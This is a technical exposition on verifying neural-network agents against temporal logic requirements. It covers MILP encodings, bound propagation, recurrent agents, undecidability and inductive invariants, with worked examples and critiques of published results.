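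It is easy to write the wrong formula even for a short requirement. Suppose a robot must visit the kitchen and then the office. Menghi and colleagues point out that an expert might write ◇(Kitchen ∧ ◇Office), which a robot also satisfies by going to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. They fix this by adding ¬Office U Kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been in the kitchen. If the two rooms do not overlap, any visit to the office must then come after the kitchen, so the corrected formula can be simplified to (¬Office U Kitchen) ∧ ◇Office, which needs no nesting.

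The formulas ◇□Goal ("reach and remain") and □◇Goal ("return again and again") differ only in the order of the operators. A pendulum that swings through the upright position forever satisfies the second but not the first. With time limits, the difference can become very small. Hosseini and colleagues tested □^{≤t} ◇^{≤t} C and ◇^{≤t} □^{≤t} C for t from 0 to 9, where C means that an agent is at one of the landmarks. A single visit at step t is enough to satisfy □^{≤t} ◇^{≤t} C, because step t is at most t steps away from each of the steps 0 to t. Making the outer limit much longer than the inner one comes closer to requiring repeated visits. For example, □^{≤100} ◇^{≤10} C requires a visit in every stretch of eleven steps that begins at step 100 or earlier.

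The reported results are also inconsistent. The paper reports that only ◇^{≤t} □^{≤t} C held, but any path that satisfies this formula has C at step t and therefore satisfies □^{≤t} ◇^{≤t} C too. The two formulas were probably swapped in print, since "reach and remain" comes first in the sentence that introduces them. If so, the agents visited a landmark but did not stay there.

### Replacing nesting with counters and flags

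With the 2019 and 2023 grammars, an engineer can still express some nested requirements by adding a variable to the environment's state to record what has happened so far. The agent doesn't observe this variable, so its behaviour stays the same.

For "respond to every Alarm within k steps", the variable is a counter n with these rules:

- If Safe holds at the current step, n is 0.
- Otherwise, if n was already positive or Alarm holds now, n goes up by 1.
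- Otherwise, n stays at 0.

The counter n starts at 0 before step 0 and measures how long the oldest unanswered alarm has been waiting. The requirement becomes □(n ≤ k), a single "always" over a single atom. In the small system, let Alarm be |x| ≥ 0.6 and Safe be |x| ≤ 0.4. On the path 1, 0.6, 0.4, … the counter takes the values 1, 2, 0 and then stays at 0, so this path meets the limit k = 2 but not k = 1. Capping n at k + 1 keeps its range finite. The update rule consists of linear cases, so the closed loop remains piecewise linear, but the MILP needs extra binary variables.

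A flag m can encode the order of events. If m changes from 0 to 1 when the robot first enters A and never changes back, then ◇(A ∧ ◇B) is equivalent to ◇(m = 1 ∧ B). With a time limit, the second formula is a bounded until whose first condition is always true.

"Reach C within k steps and remain there for ever" can be written without bounded until. If C holds for ever from some step no later than k, it also holds for ever from step k, so ◇^{≤k} □C is equivalent to ○^k □C. With a counter s that counts the steps and stops at k, this becomes □(s ≥ k → C). In the small system, |x_t| is never more than 0.2 + 0.8/2^t, so every path satisfies the requirement when C is |x| ≤ 0.25 and k = 4.

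The drawback is that part of the requirement moves into the model of the environment, where reviewers are less likely to look for it. A wrong update rule changes the requirement just as a wrong formula would. Clocks remain useful when nesting is available, though. Schön and colleagues write the rule for a mine rover that has placed an explosive as

□(explosive → (¬deadline U ¬blast_zone)),

where "deadline" becomes true when a clock in the rover's state reaches 30, 60 or 120. The rover must leave the blast zone before then.

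### Safety and liveness

No counter can do the same for □◇Goal, because no finite part of a run can violate it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a requirement as the set of all infinite sequences of states that meet it. A requirement is a safety property if every sequence that violates it does so within finitely many steps, after which no continuation can repair the violation. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that meets the requirement. The continuation can be any sequence of states, including one that the system could never produce.

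□C is a safety property, because a single state outside C violates it. ◇C, ◇□C and □◇C are liveness properties as long as some state satisfies C, since after any finite beginning the sequence could still enter C and stay there. "Always" applied to a plain condition can express only safety properties, even with a counter or flag, whose value depends only on the steps so far. The bounded formulas of the older grammars are also safety properties, so neither kind of formula can express □◇Goal exactly.

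An until formula is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. ψ U φ combines the safety property that ψ does not fail before φ holds with the liveness property that φ eventually holds. Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement P can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. Call a finite beginning irreparable if no continuation of it meets P. The safety part consists of all sequences without an irreparable beginning, and the liveness part consists of P together with all sequences that have an irreparable beginning. Every finite sequence has a continuation in the liveness part, because either some continuation meets P or the sequence is irreparable and all its continuations are in the liveness part. The only sequences in both parts are those that meet P.

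A time limit turns a liveness property into a safety property. If C has not held by step k, ◇^{≤k} C is false whatever happens later. The formula □(Alarm → ◇^{≤k} Safe) has no horizon, since an alarm can come at any time, but each late response still violates it permanently. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) describes response at some point as a classic liveness property, and response within a set time as having many characteristics of safety. The version with a limit is usually the better engineering requirement, because □(Alarm → ◇Safe) allows a robot to take arbitrarily long to respond.

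Adding a limit to ◇ can turn a true formula into a false one. Suppose a cart is parked in its bay. Someone may push it out once, at any step, and it then returns at the next step and stays. On every path the cart is eventually in the bay for good, so the system satisfies ◇□Bay. It does not satisfy ◇^{≤k} □Bay for any k, because the push may come after step k.

A run can violate a safety property even if each of its states is acceptable on its own. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, a tutorial for another temporal specification language, gives the example of requiring that at least one of two servers stay online throughout. A run in which one server drops out and returns, and the other drops out later, violates this requirement because the same server must stay online, even though a server was online at every moment. Similarly, □(x ≤ 0) ∨ □(x ≥ 0), "the state never changes sign", allows any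 single value of x, but a run that contains both a negative and a positive value violates it.

### "Or" and "not" across all paths

On a single path, "or" and "not" behave as in ordinary logic. They behave differently for a system, because S ⊨ φ means that φ is true on every path. A system can satisfy φ ∨ ψ without satisfying either φ or ψ, and it can satisfy neither φ nor ¬φ if φ is true on some paths and false on others. "And" does carry over to systems. S ⊨ φ ∧ ψ holds exactly when S ⊨ φ and S ⊨ ψ both hold, so a verifier can check the two parts separately.

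With "or", separate checks can give the wrong answer. Consider the requirement that if the small system's state is positive, the next state is at least −0.1. As a formula it is

(x ≤ 0) ∨ ○(x ≥ −0.1).

The formula (x ≤ 0) ∨ ○(x ≥ −0.1) holds on every path. If x₀ > 0, then x₁ ≥ −0.1, because x₁ = x₀/2 + w and the disturbance w is at least −0.1. But x ≤ 0 fails on paths that start at 1, and ○(x ≥ −0.1) fails on paths that start at −1. So the system satisfies the whole formula but neither half on its own. Requirements with "if" are very common, and each contains such an "or".

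A system can fail a formula without satisfying its negation. It fails □P if even one path contains a state where P is false, but it satisfies ¬□P only if every path contains such a state.

Both problems affect the theory of Hosseini and colleagues. Their Lemma 3 states that if S ⊨ φ and S ⊨ ψ are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether they hold, then S ⊨ φ ∧ ψ, S ⊨ φ ∨ ψ and S ⊨ ¬φ are decidable too. They present this as an immediate consequence of their results on single atoms. The separate answers for φ and ψ do determine the answer for φ ∧ ψ. But two negative answers don't determine whether S ⊨ φ ∨ ψ holds, and a negative answer for φ doesn't determine whether S ⊨ ¬φ holds.

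The lemma does not hold in general without a time limit. Piecewise linear systems can simulate computer programs, so we can build a family of systems that each simulate one program and have an extra initial state in which the program has already halted. If φ is the "always" formula "the program never halts", then S ⊨ φ is false for every system in the family because of the extra state, so deciding it is trivial. But S ⊨ ¬φ is true only if the simulated program also halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

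Hosseini and colleagues use the lemma to derive their main result, that an algorithm can decide every bounded formula. The result is still correct, but its proof needs a different last step. "Next" can be moved inside the other connectives, so ○(φ ∨ ψ) equals ○φ ∨ ○ψ, and likewise for "and" and "not". Every bounded formula can therefore be rewritten as a Boolean combination of formulas ○^i (c·x ≤ d), each of which is an inequality c·x_i ≤ d on the state at step i. The verifier negates the whole combination and adds the constraints that make x₀, x₁, … a path of the system, which gives one constraint problem. A solution is a single path that violates the whole formula. The problem is decidable because it splits into finitely many systems of linear inequalities.

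For the "or" formula above, the problem consists of the conditions −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1, −0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1, x₁ = x₀/2 + w, x₀ > 0 and x₁ < −0.1. The first four imply x₁ > −0.1, which contradicts the fifth, so no solution exists and the formula holds.

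## Checking formulas with a time limit

To check a bounded formula with horizon k, a verifier searches for states x₀, x₁, …, x_k that begin a path and violate the formula. A MILP solver can carry out this search once the closed loop and the negated formula are written as linear constraints.

### From the closed loop to linear constraints

Every quantity in the loop gets a separate variable for each step. In the small system, whose policy is a = ReLU(−x/2) − ReLU(x/2), let p_t and q_t be the outputs of the two ReLU units at step t. Three steps of the loop then consist of −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1 and, for t = 0, 1 and 2,

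- p_t = ReLU(−x_t/2) and q_t = ReLU(x_t/2);
- x_{t+1} = x_t + p_t − q_t + w_t;
- −0.1 ≤ w_t ≤ 0.1.

Only the ReLU equations are not linear. The standard way to make them linear is the big-M method. Suppose y = ReLU(z), and the verifier knows that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. It adds a binary variable δ and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

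If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. So each value of δ selects one of the two linear pieces. In a footnote, Hosseini and colleagues instead describe the big-M method with the equation y = δz, which a MILP cannot contain directly because δz is a product of two variables.

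*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2, two units a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the output y = −a − b. Two binary variables indicate whether each unit is active, and checking the four resulting cases shows that y is always greater than −5. If only the first unit is active, y = −(x₁ + x₂), which is at least −4. If only the second is active, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least −4. In the other two cases, x₁ + x₂ must be 0, so y is 0.

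The choice of l and u affects the solver's speed. A solver usually begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem, and fixes δ at 0 or 1 only where necessary. In this relaxed problem, a unit whose input z is bounded between −0.5 and 0.5 can output up to 0.25 at z = 0, where the correct output is 0. If the bounds are −10 and 10, the relaxed output at z = 0 can reach 5, and the solver has to examine more cases before it can rule anything out.

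Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, encoded single networks this way a year before the first paper on closed loops. They replaced both −l and u with one constant M, the larger of the two. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) calls the resulting bounds slightly worse, but the difference can be large when −l and u are far apart. For an input z between −1 and 9, the relaxed output at z = 0 can reach 0.9 with separate constants and 4.5 with M = 9.

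### Adding the negated formula

The until requirement says that the small system must reach the target |x| ≤ 0.3 within three steps and keep |x| ≤ 1 until then. A path violates it by missing the target at every step from 0 to 3 or by leaving [−1, 1] before reaching the target. The verifier encodes both violations, but no path of this system leaves [−1, 1], so only the first matters here.

Missing the target at step t means that x_t > 0.3 or x_t < −0.3. This "or" takes another binary variable e_t, and a margin s replaces the strict inequalities:

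x_t ≥ 0.3 + s − M·(1 − e_t), x_t ≤ −0.3 − s + M·e_t.

If M is large enough, the value of e_t determines which of the two inequalities has an effect. The solver then maximizes s. The maximum is 0, because the path 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 ends exactly on the edge of the target and no path does worse. Only a positive margin would be a violation, so the requirement holds.

With a smaller target, |x| ≤ 0.25, the largest margin is 0.05. The solver can return x₀ = 1 and w₀ = w₁ = w₂ = 0.1, a complete counterexample that an engineer can replay in a simulation.

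With N binary variables, a solver may have to examine up to 2^N linear problems. Bounded formulas are decidable because this number is finite, but it is enormous even for small agents, since a policy with 64 ReLU units contributes 640 binary variables over ten steps. Solvers skip most of the cases. If a solver fixes a few of the δs and the relaxed problem has no solution, it can discard every case that shares those values. But the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* concludes that performance depends on the quality of both the solver and the encoding.

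### Checking "until" one step at a time

Instead of building the whole problem at once, the 2019 algorithm of Akintunde and colleagues for C₁ U^{≤k} C₂ adds one step at a time, so it can often stop early. It keeps constraints that describe all paths which have not yet reached C₂. In each round, it

1. adds the negation of C₂ at the current step, and returns "true" if no path is left;
2. returns "false" if one of the remaining paths violates C₁ at the current step;
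3. otherwise adds the constraints for one more step of the loop.

If the rounds run out, some path has missed C₂ throughout, and the algorithm returns "false".

The algorithms for "until" and ○^k C both loop "for n ← 0 until k", and the pseudocode doesn't make clear whether this includes n = k. The algorithm for "until" needs that round, for k + 1 in total, because C₂ may first become true at step k and the proof relies on testing it there. The algorithm for ○^k C adds one step per round and tests C at the end, so it needs only k rounds. Including n = k would make it test the state one step too late.

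In the small system, the fourth round changes the result. The 2019 grammar has no "and", so this example uses the one-sided formula (x ≤ 1) U^{≤3} (x ≤ 0.3). Among the paths that have not reached the target, the largest values of x in the first three rounds are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. In the fourth round the algorithm adds the constraint x₃ > 0.3, which cannot be satisfied, and correctly returns "true". If it stopped after three rounds, it would return "false" for a formula that holds.

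### Encoding the agent's memory

A feed-forward agent needs one copy of its network per step. A recurrent agent takes more work to encode, because each action also depends on earlier observations. Akintunde and colleagues unrolled the recurrent network so that they could use their existing program for feed-forward agents. For n observations, the unrolled network has one layer per observation and receives all n of them at the start, so it has to carry the later ones along until it reaches the right layer. The paper compares two ways of doing this:

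- *Input on Start* multiplies every observation by the weight matrix W_x in the first layer and carries the results.
- *Input on Demand* carries the observations themselves and multiplies each by W_x only in the layer that uses it.

In both versions, the carried numbers must bypass the ReLU, because it would turn a negative angle or velocity into zero. The definitions list only weight matrices and omit this exception.

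The test case was a pendulum that an agent with 16 hidden units had to keep upright by pushing with a force of −1 or 1. The agent received the angle θ and the angular velocity, so Input on Start carries 16 numbers per observation and Input on Demand only two. The pendulum started upright or up to π/64 to the right, with a velocity between 0 and 0.3 to the right. The formula ○^n(θ > −ε) requires that after n steps it lean less than ε to the left. For ε = π/10, the results were:

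| Steps | Variables, Start | Variables, Demand | Time, Start | Time, Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,917 | 2,237 | 20.57 s | 10.04 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 73.97 s | 13.99 s |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54.30 s | 31.93 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 s | 0.689 s |

At eight steps Input on Demand was about a thousand times faster, but that gap probably reflects how soon each search happened to find a violation. Input on Demand's own time fell from 31.93 to 0.689 seconds even though the problem had grown, probably because the formula holds up to seven steps and fails at eight. A solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds, but it must rule out every case to prove a formula. For smaller values of ε, the same drop comes earlier, and for ε = π/70 it comes at three steps, where the paper reports a counterexample. From five to seven steps, Input on Demand was only 1.7 to 5.3 times faster.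 Akintunde and colleagues write that it was faster in all cases, but Input on Start was slightly ahead in five of the tests with two or three steps.

In the counterexample for ε = π/70, the pendulum starts upright and at rest. The agent pushes it to the left three times and never corrects, and the angle reaches −0.046. This is a flaw in the agent's behaviour, but the angle's magnitude exceeds π/70 (about 0.045) by only about 0.001. The verified model replaces the pendulum's nonlinear dynamics with a piecewise linear approximation, and an error of 0.001 in that approximation could change whether the formula holds.

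All of these tests used "next", and the program seems to have counted the steps correctly. At n = 1, both versions have 273 variables. The two constructions are identical for one observation and differ for two, so the program must have taken one step.

In both versions, the number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps. This is because the problem contains a separate unrolled network for the action at each step t, with about t layers that carry up to t observations each. Marzari and Marchesini write that unrolling has exponential complexity in the horizon, which may be true of the solving time but is not true of the problem's size.

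Hosseini and Lomuscio avoided the repeated networks in 2023 by making the hidden state a variable of the MILP. Each step adds the update equation of the recurrent layer once and uses the hidden state from the previous step instead of recomputing it from the first observation, so the size of the problem is proportional to the number of steps. Eight steps take eight copies of the recurrent layer, where unrolling takes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36, and earlier observations don't have to be carried forward. They call the method recursive because the constraints for t steps are those for t − 1 steps plus one more copy.

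Their pseudocode for ○^k C has two mistakes. It starts from the states that satisfy C instead of the initial states. It also treats every possible action as possible in every possible state, which in the small system would pair the state 1 with the action 0.5. A MILP excludes such pairs if the policy and environment constraints use the same variable x_t, as Hosseini and colleagues' constraints did in 2025.

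### Bound propagation

Exact solving can take hours, so bound propagation, a faster method, is worth trying first. It starts with a lower and an upper bound on each input and computes bounds, layer by layer, on everything that depends on the inputs. Hosseini and colleagues extend this through time by passing the bounds on the state and the hidden state at one step through the policy and the environment to get bounds at the next. The result is a box that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. The method is sound but not complete. If the formula holds in the whole box, it holds for the system; otherwise the method returns "unknown".

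Interval arithmetic, the simplest version, gives loose bounds on the small system. If −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, each ReLU unit outputs between 0 and 0.5, so a lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the bounds on x, a and w puts the next state between −1.6 and 1.6. The upper bound combines x = 1 with a = 0.5, although the policy always chooses a = −0.5 at that state. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic ignores how a depends on x, and here the action opposes the state.

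Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each unit with linear functions of its input. If |x| ≤ r, the input z = x/2 of the second unit lies between −r/2 and r/2, and

ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + r/4.

Either ReLU(z) ≥ z or ReLU(z) ≥ 0 can serve as the lower bound, since both are true. With the first, a is at most r/4 − 3x/4. The next state x + a + w is then at most x/4 + r/4 + 0.1, which is never more than r/2 + 0.1, the exact value. With the second, the same calculation gives the looser bound r + 0.1. The table lists the largest |x| that each method allows.

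| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds with ReLU(z) ≥ z | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds with ReLU(z) ≥ 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Intervals | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.85 | 5.88 |

Interval bounds grow by more than half at every step, even though the reachable states shrink towards zero. The bounds cannot prove even the next-step requirement, |x₁| ≤ 0.6.

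Memory causes the same trouble. The example that Hosseini and colleagues use is a recurrent network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, which can take any values between 0 and 1 at every step, and a memory z that starts at 0:

- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂);
- z_t = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z_{t−1}).

The requirement is that z ≤ 2 after two steps and after three. Interval arithmetic gives y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0, so z can rise by at most 1 per step. The upper bounds on z after steps 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1, 2 and 3, which proves the requirement at step 2 but not at step 3. The paper concludes that bound propagation shows the requirement to be false at step 3, but these bounds alone leave the answer unknown.

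In fact z is always 0. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ = x₁ + x₂. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁, and otherwise y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂). Neither can be positive, so z never rises above its starting value, and the requirement holds at every step. Linear bounds are somewhere in between. The bound y₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 implies that z rises by at most 0.5 per step, which proves z ≤ 2 at steps 3 and 4 but not at step 5.

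The value z = 3 is the kind of unreachable memory that Marzari and Marchesini object to. They add that such errors accumulate over long horizons.

### Testing an atom on a box

When propagation reaches the last step, the program has a box ℓ ≤ x ≤ u and must check whether c·x ≤ d holds everywhere in it. Hosseini and colleagues' printed algorithm tests only the corners ℓ and u, and returns "true" if c·ℓ ≤ d and c·u ≤ d.

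This test is wrong if c has both positive and negative entries. Take c = (1, −1), d = 0 and the unit box, where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The atom requires the first coordinate to be no larger than the second. At the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), c·x is 0, so the test returns "true". But at (1, 0), c·x is 1, which violates the atom. If the coordinates were the positions of two cars, the program would certify that the first never overtakes the second, even though the bounds allow it.

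The correct test uses the largest value of c·x in the box,

max c·x = Σ_j max(c_j·ℓ_j, c_j·u_j),

which takes the upper bound u_j where c_j is positive and the lower bound ℓ_j where c_j is negative. The atom holds throughout the box exactly if this sum is at most d. It costs no more than the printed test, and without it the method is not sound.

The mistake does not seem to have affected the published experiments. The experiments that bound propagation settled by itself involve only one coordinate, the angle of a lunar lander, and the two corners are enough for one coordinate. The formulas about landmarks contain atoms with mixed signs, but the MILP solver produced all the answers for them.

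Even exact bounds on each state cannot prove some formulas that contain "or". For example, the small system satisfies (x ≤ 0) ∨ ○(x ≥ −0.1) but does not satisfy either half alone. The proof depends on which x₁ can follow which x₀, and separate ranges for the two states do not contain that information. A MILP contains it because both states appear in the same constraints.

### Using bounds to simplify the exact problem

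Bounds that are too loose to prove a formula can still make the exact problem smaller. If the input of a ReLU unit is certain to be at least 0, the unit returns its input, and if the input is certain to be at most 0, the unit returns 0, so neither case needs a binary variable. The remaining units get tighter constants l and u. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. In their example network, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the unit y₂ needs no binary variable, and three steps take six binary variables instead of nine. Loose bounds cannot cause false alarms here because the exact MILP solver still gives the final answer.

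How much this saves depends on the bounds. If the small system starts anywhere in [−1, 1], the sign of x is never certain and no unit drops out. If it starts between 0.5 and 1, both units drop out at the first step. Interval bounds put x₁ between −0.1 and 0.85, so the second step still needs binary variables. Linear bounds give the exact range, 0.15 to 0.6, so both units drop out at the second step too.

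*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used this simplification for single networks. Its program first computes quick, coarse bounds for every unit, then uses slower methods, such as solving a linear program, only if a better bound could still simplify the problem. Sosnin and Tsay (2024) compared several such strategies for neural controllers in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. They consider tight bounds especially important over several time steps, because the bounds have to pass through every step.

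### Lunar Lander

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three generations of methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. The agent receives its position, its angle θ and whether each leg is touching the ground, but not its velocity, so it needs memory. It has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The wind makes the environment non-deterministic. The formula ○^t(|θ| < ε) requires the lander to be nearly upright after t steps. Each test had a limit of 10,000 seconds on a 16-core workstation. The running times for ε = π/30, in seconds, were:

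| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | With bounds and adaptive splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The largest improvement came from the recursive encoding, which at five steps was already about a hundred times faster than unrolling. The 2023 and 2025 columns come from the same program, but the bounds and adaptive splitting were switched off for the 2023 column, so these additions account for the difference.

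The published times do not support the paper's claim that the additions make verification around an order of magnitude faster at larger numbers of steps. At ten steps, the speedup is 3.5 times for ε = π/30, 4.1 times for π/20 and 3.9 times for π/10. From four to eight steps, it is between 1.3 and 1.7 times. It exceeds a factor of ten only in the first two or three steps, where bound propagation alone settles the formula and the 2023 method takes less than half a minute. The speedup increases towards the end. Between seven and ten steps, the time for ε = π/30 grew 9.4-fold with the 2023 method and 3.9-fold with the new one. The speedup could therefore reach a factor of ten at longer horizons, but the experiment stops at ten steps.

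### Simple Spread

The second experiment with bounded formulas used Simple Spread, the landmark task, with two or four agents and an equal number of landmarks. Each agent has two recurrent layers of eight units, so four agents together have 64 recurrent units, as many as the lunar lander agent. The nested formulas are □^{≤t} ◇^{≤t} C and ◇^{≤t} □^{≤t} C, where C means that the first agent is at a landmark. Their horizon is 2t, at most 18 steps.

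The running time grew almost exponentially with t, and bound propagation settled none of the cases. This is unsurprising, because C is an "or" over the landmarks and "eventually" is an "or" over the steps. The agent may reach different landmarks at different times from different starting points, so a single alternative rarely holds for every starting point.

At t = 0, both formulas require only that the agent start at a landmark. The agents could start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2, so both formulas must fail at t = 0. The reported result that one of them held can therefore only apply to larger values of t.

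Horizons of 10 or 18 steps cover little physical time. The standard version of Lunar Lander simulates 50 steps per second, so the longest formula in that experiment covers a fifth of a second, while a landing takes hundreds of steps. At the measured rates of growth, adding more copies of the loop will not reach the end of a landing. Checking a whole landing requires an argument that covers many steps at once, such as an inductive invariant.

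## Checking "always" and "eventually" without a time limit

A bounded check is sometimes enough to prove or refute a formula without a time limit. If an agent can enter a forbidden region at step 7, a check with horizon 7 finds the path and refutes "always avoid the region". If every path reaches a target within 20 steps, a check with horizon 20 proves "eventually reach the target". Proving an "always" or refuting an "eventually" is harder, because both are claims about infinitely many steps.

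### Why no algorithm decides every formula

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts. So if closed loops can simulate all Turing machines, no algorithm can decide "eventually halted" for every closed loop.

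A few real numbers can store a Turing machine's full configuration. One number holds the tape to the left of the reading head and another holds the tape to the right, with one decimal digit per cell and the nearest cell first. Suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, and the number for the right side is 0.12. Multiplying it by 10 gives 1.2. The whole part, 1, is the nearest symbol, and the remainder, 0.2, holds the rest of the tape on that side. To put a 2 in front of 0.12, compute (2 + 0.12)/10 = 0.212. Every step is linear except taking the whole part.

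Hosseini and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. In their construction, the agent sees the full state and its action becomes the next state, so the network does all the computing. An algorithm that could always decide whether the state's first coordinate eventually exceeds a constant between 0 and 1 would solve the halting problem.

The argument needs numbers with unlimited digits because the tape is unlimited. In *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) consider piecewise linear systems that round every coordinate down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ after each step. Such a system has finitely many states, so the question becomes decidable. But it is PSPACE-complete, so its worst cases are probably even harder than those of the NP-complete problems behind bounded checks.

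### The disputed proof for agents without memory

In a footnote, Hosseini and colleagues reject an earlier undecidability proof for agents without memory. That proof relies on building the floor function, which rounds a number down to a whole number, from ReLU units. They object that the floor function jumps at every whole number, while any function built from finitely many ReLU units is continuous.

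The objection is correct for the floor function on the whole interval from 0 to 3, but the simulation doesn't need the whole interval. With the symbols 0, 1 and 2, the number to be rounded is a digit followed by a tail of at most 0.222…, so it lies in [0, 0.23], [1, 1.23] or [2, 2.23]. The continuous function

ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 2) + ReLU(3x − 4) − ReLU(3x − 5)

equals 0, 1 and 2 on these three intervals and rises only in the gaps between them. The proof therefore seems easy to repair. Bazille and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose: they write the binary digits 0 and 1 as 1 and 4 in base 5 to keep neighbouring encodings apart.

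The result doesn't depend on this proof. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) showed that repeatedly applying a piecewise linear map in two dimensions can carry out any computation. Bazille and colleagues state that, for continuous maps, no algorithm can therefore always decide whether *some* path from one region reaches another, or whether *every* path does. Feed-forward ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear map, so both questions are undecidable even for a memoryless agent with two state coordinates whose action becomes the next state.

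*Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) describes the question as a longstanding open problem for maps with one coordinate, even those with only two pieces.

### The answers that a search will find

Even when a problem is undecidable, a search may be guaranteed to find one of the two answers whenever that answer is correct. If □C is false, some path leaves C at some step, and checks with horizons 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually reach that step. If □C is true, the checks continue forever without giving an answer.

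When an "eventually" property holds, the search can be guaranteed to confirm it. *The Topological Entropy of Iterated Piecewise Affine Maps is Uncomputable* (Koiran, 2001) uses an argument that applies here if the loop is deterministic and continuous, the set of initial states is closed and bounded, and the target excludes its own boundary. Suppose every path reaches the target. Each initial state then gets there after some number of steps, and all initial states close enough to it are also in the target after that many steps. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the initial set, so the largest of their step numbers is a time limit that works for every path.

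If the target includes its boundary, there may be no time limit within which every path reaches it, even if every path eventually does. Let x′ = min(1, 2x), let x start anywhere in [0, 1], and let the target be "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1". The path from 0 starts in the target, and all others double until they reach 1, so the "eventually" formula holds. But for any time limit, paths that start close enough to 0 take longer, so every version of the formula with a time limit fails.

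### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains all initial states and that no step leaves. If every state in the set satisfies C, then □C holds.

For the small system, where x′ = x/2 + w, the interval [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant because it contains every initial state and one step takes it into [−0.6, 0.6]. This proves the first section's requirement that |x| ≤ 1 always holds. A MILP solver can check the step by showing that no state in [−1, 1] has a successor outside the interval. The search involves only one copy of the loop, however long the agent runs. If the agent has memory, the invariant must be a set of pairs (x, h), because the next state also depends on the hidden state h.

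The 2023 algorithm of Hosseini and Lomuscio tests only one candidate invariant, the safe set C itself, so it can miss a true property. Let x′ = −2x, starting from 0, with the safe set [−1, 1]. The only path is 0, 0, 0, …, which is always safe, but a step from 1 leads to −2, so [−1, 1] is not inductive. The algorithm returns "false", although the smaller set {0} is an invariant and proves the formula. Its "false" answers should therefore be treated as "unknown".

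The printed version also pairs states with actions that the agent takes only in other states, as the paper's bounded algorithm does, so in the small system the test fails even for |x| ≤ 1. This version also never checks that the initial states lie in C. If they don't, □C is false at step 0, but the test can still return "true".

### Two searches for an invariant

Hosseini and colleagues replaced this test in 2025 with two searches that run side by side.

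The *minimal* search starts from the initial states and computes the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a step reaches no new states, the union of the sets so far is the smallest invariant. In the small system this happens at the first step, since [−0.6, 0.6] lies inside [−1, 1].

The search may never end, even for an easy formula. Suppose the small system starts in [0.9, 1] instead. The reachable sets are then

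[0.9, 1], [0.35, 0.6], [0.075, 0.4], [−0.0625, 0.3], …

The lower end approaches −0.2 but never reaches it, so every step adds new states.

The *maximal* search starts from the whole state space and computes which states can still occur after one step, after two steps and so on. If all the remaining states satisfy C, only the first few steps need a separate check. With the state space [−2, 2], the small system can only be in [−1.1, 1.1] after one step and in [−0.65, 0.65] after two. This proves |x| ≤ 1 from step 2 onwards, wherever the system starts.

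The maximal search is also easier to run with a MILP solver, because it is an ordinary bounded check with a larger set of initial states. The minimal search has to look for a state that is reachable in t steps but not in fewer. A MILP cannot directly express the second condition, because it is a claim about all shorter runs rather than the existence of one run. Boxes from bound propagation avoid this difficulty. If the box for step t lies inside the union of the earlier boxes, that union is an invariant, though not necessarily the smallest one.

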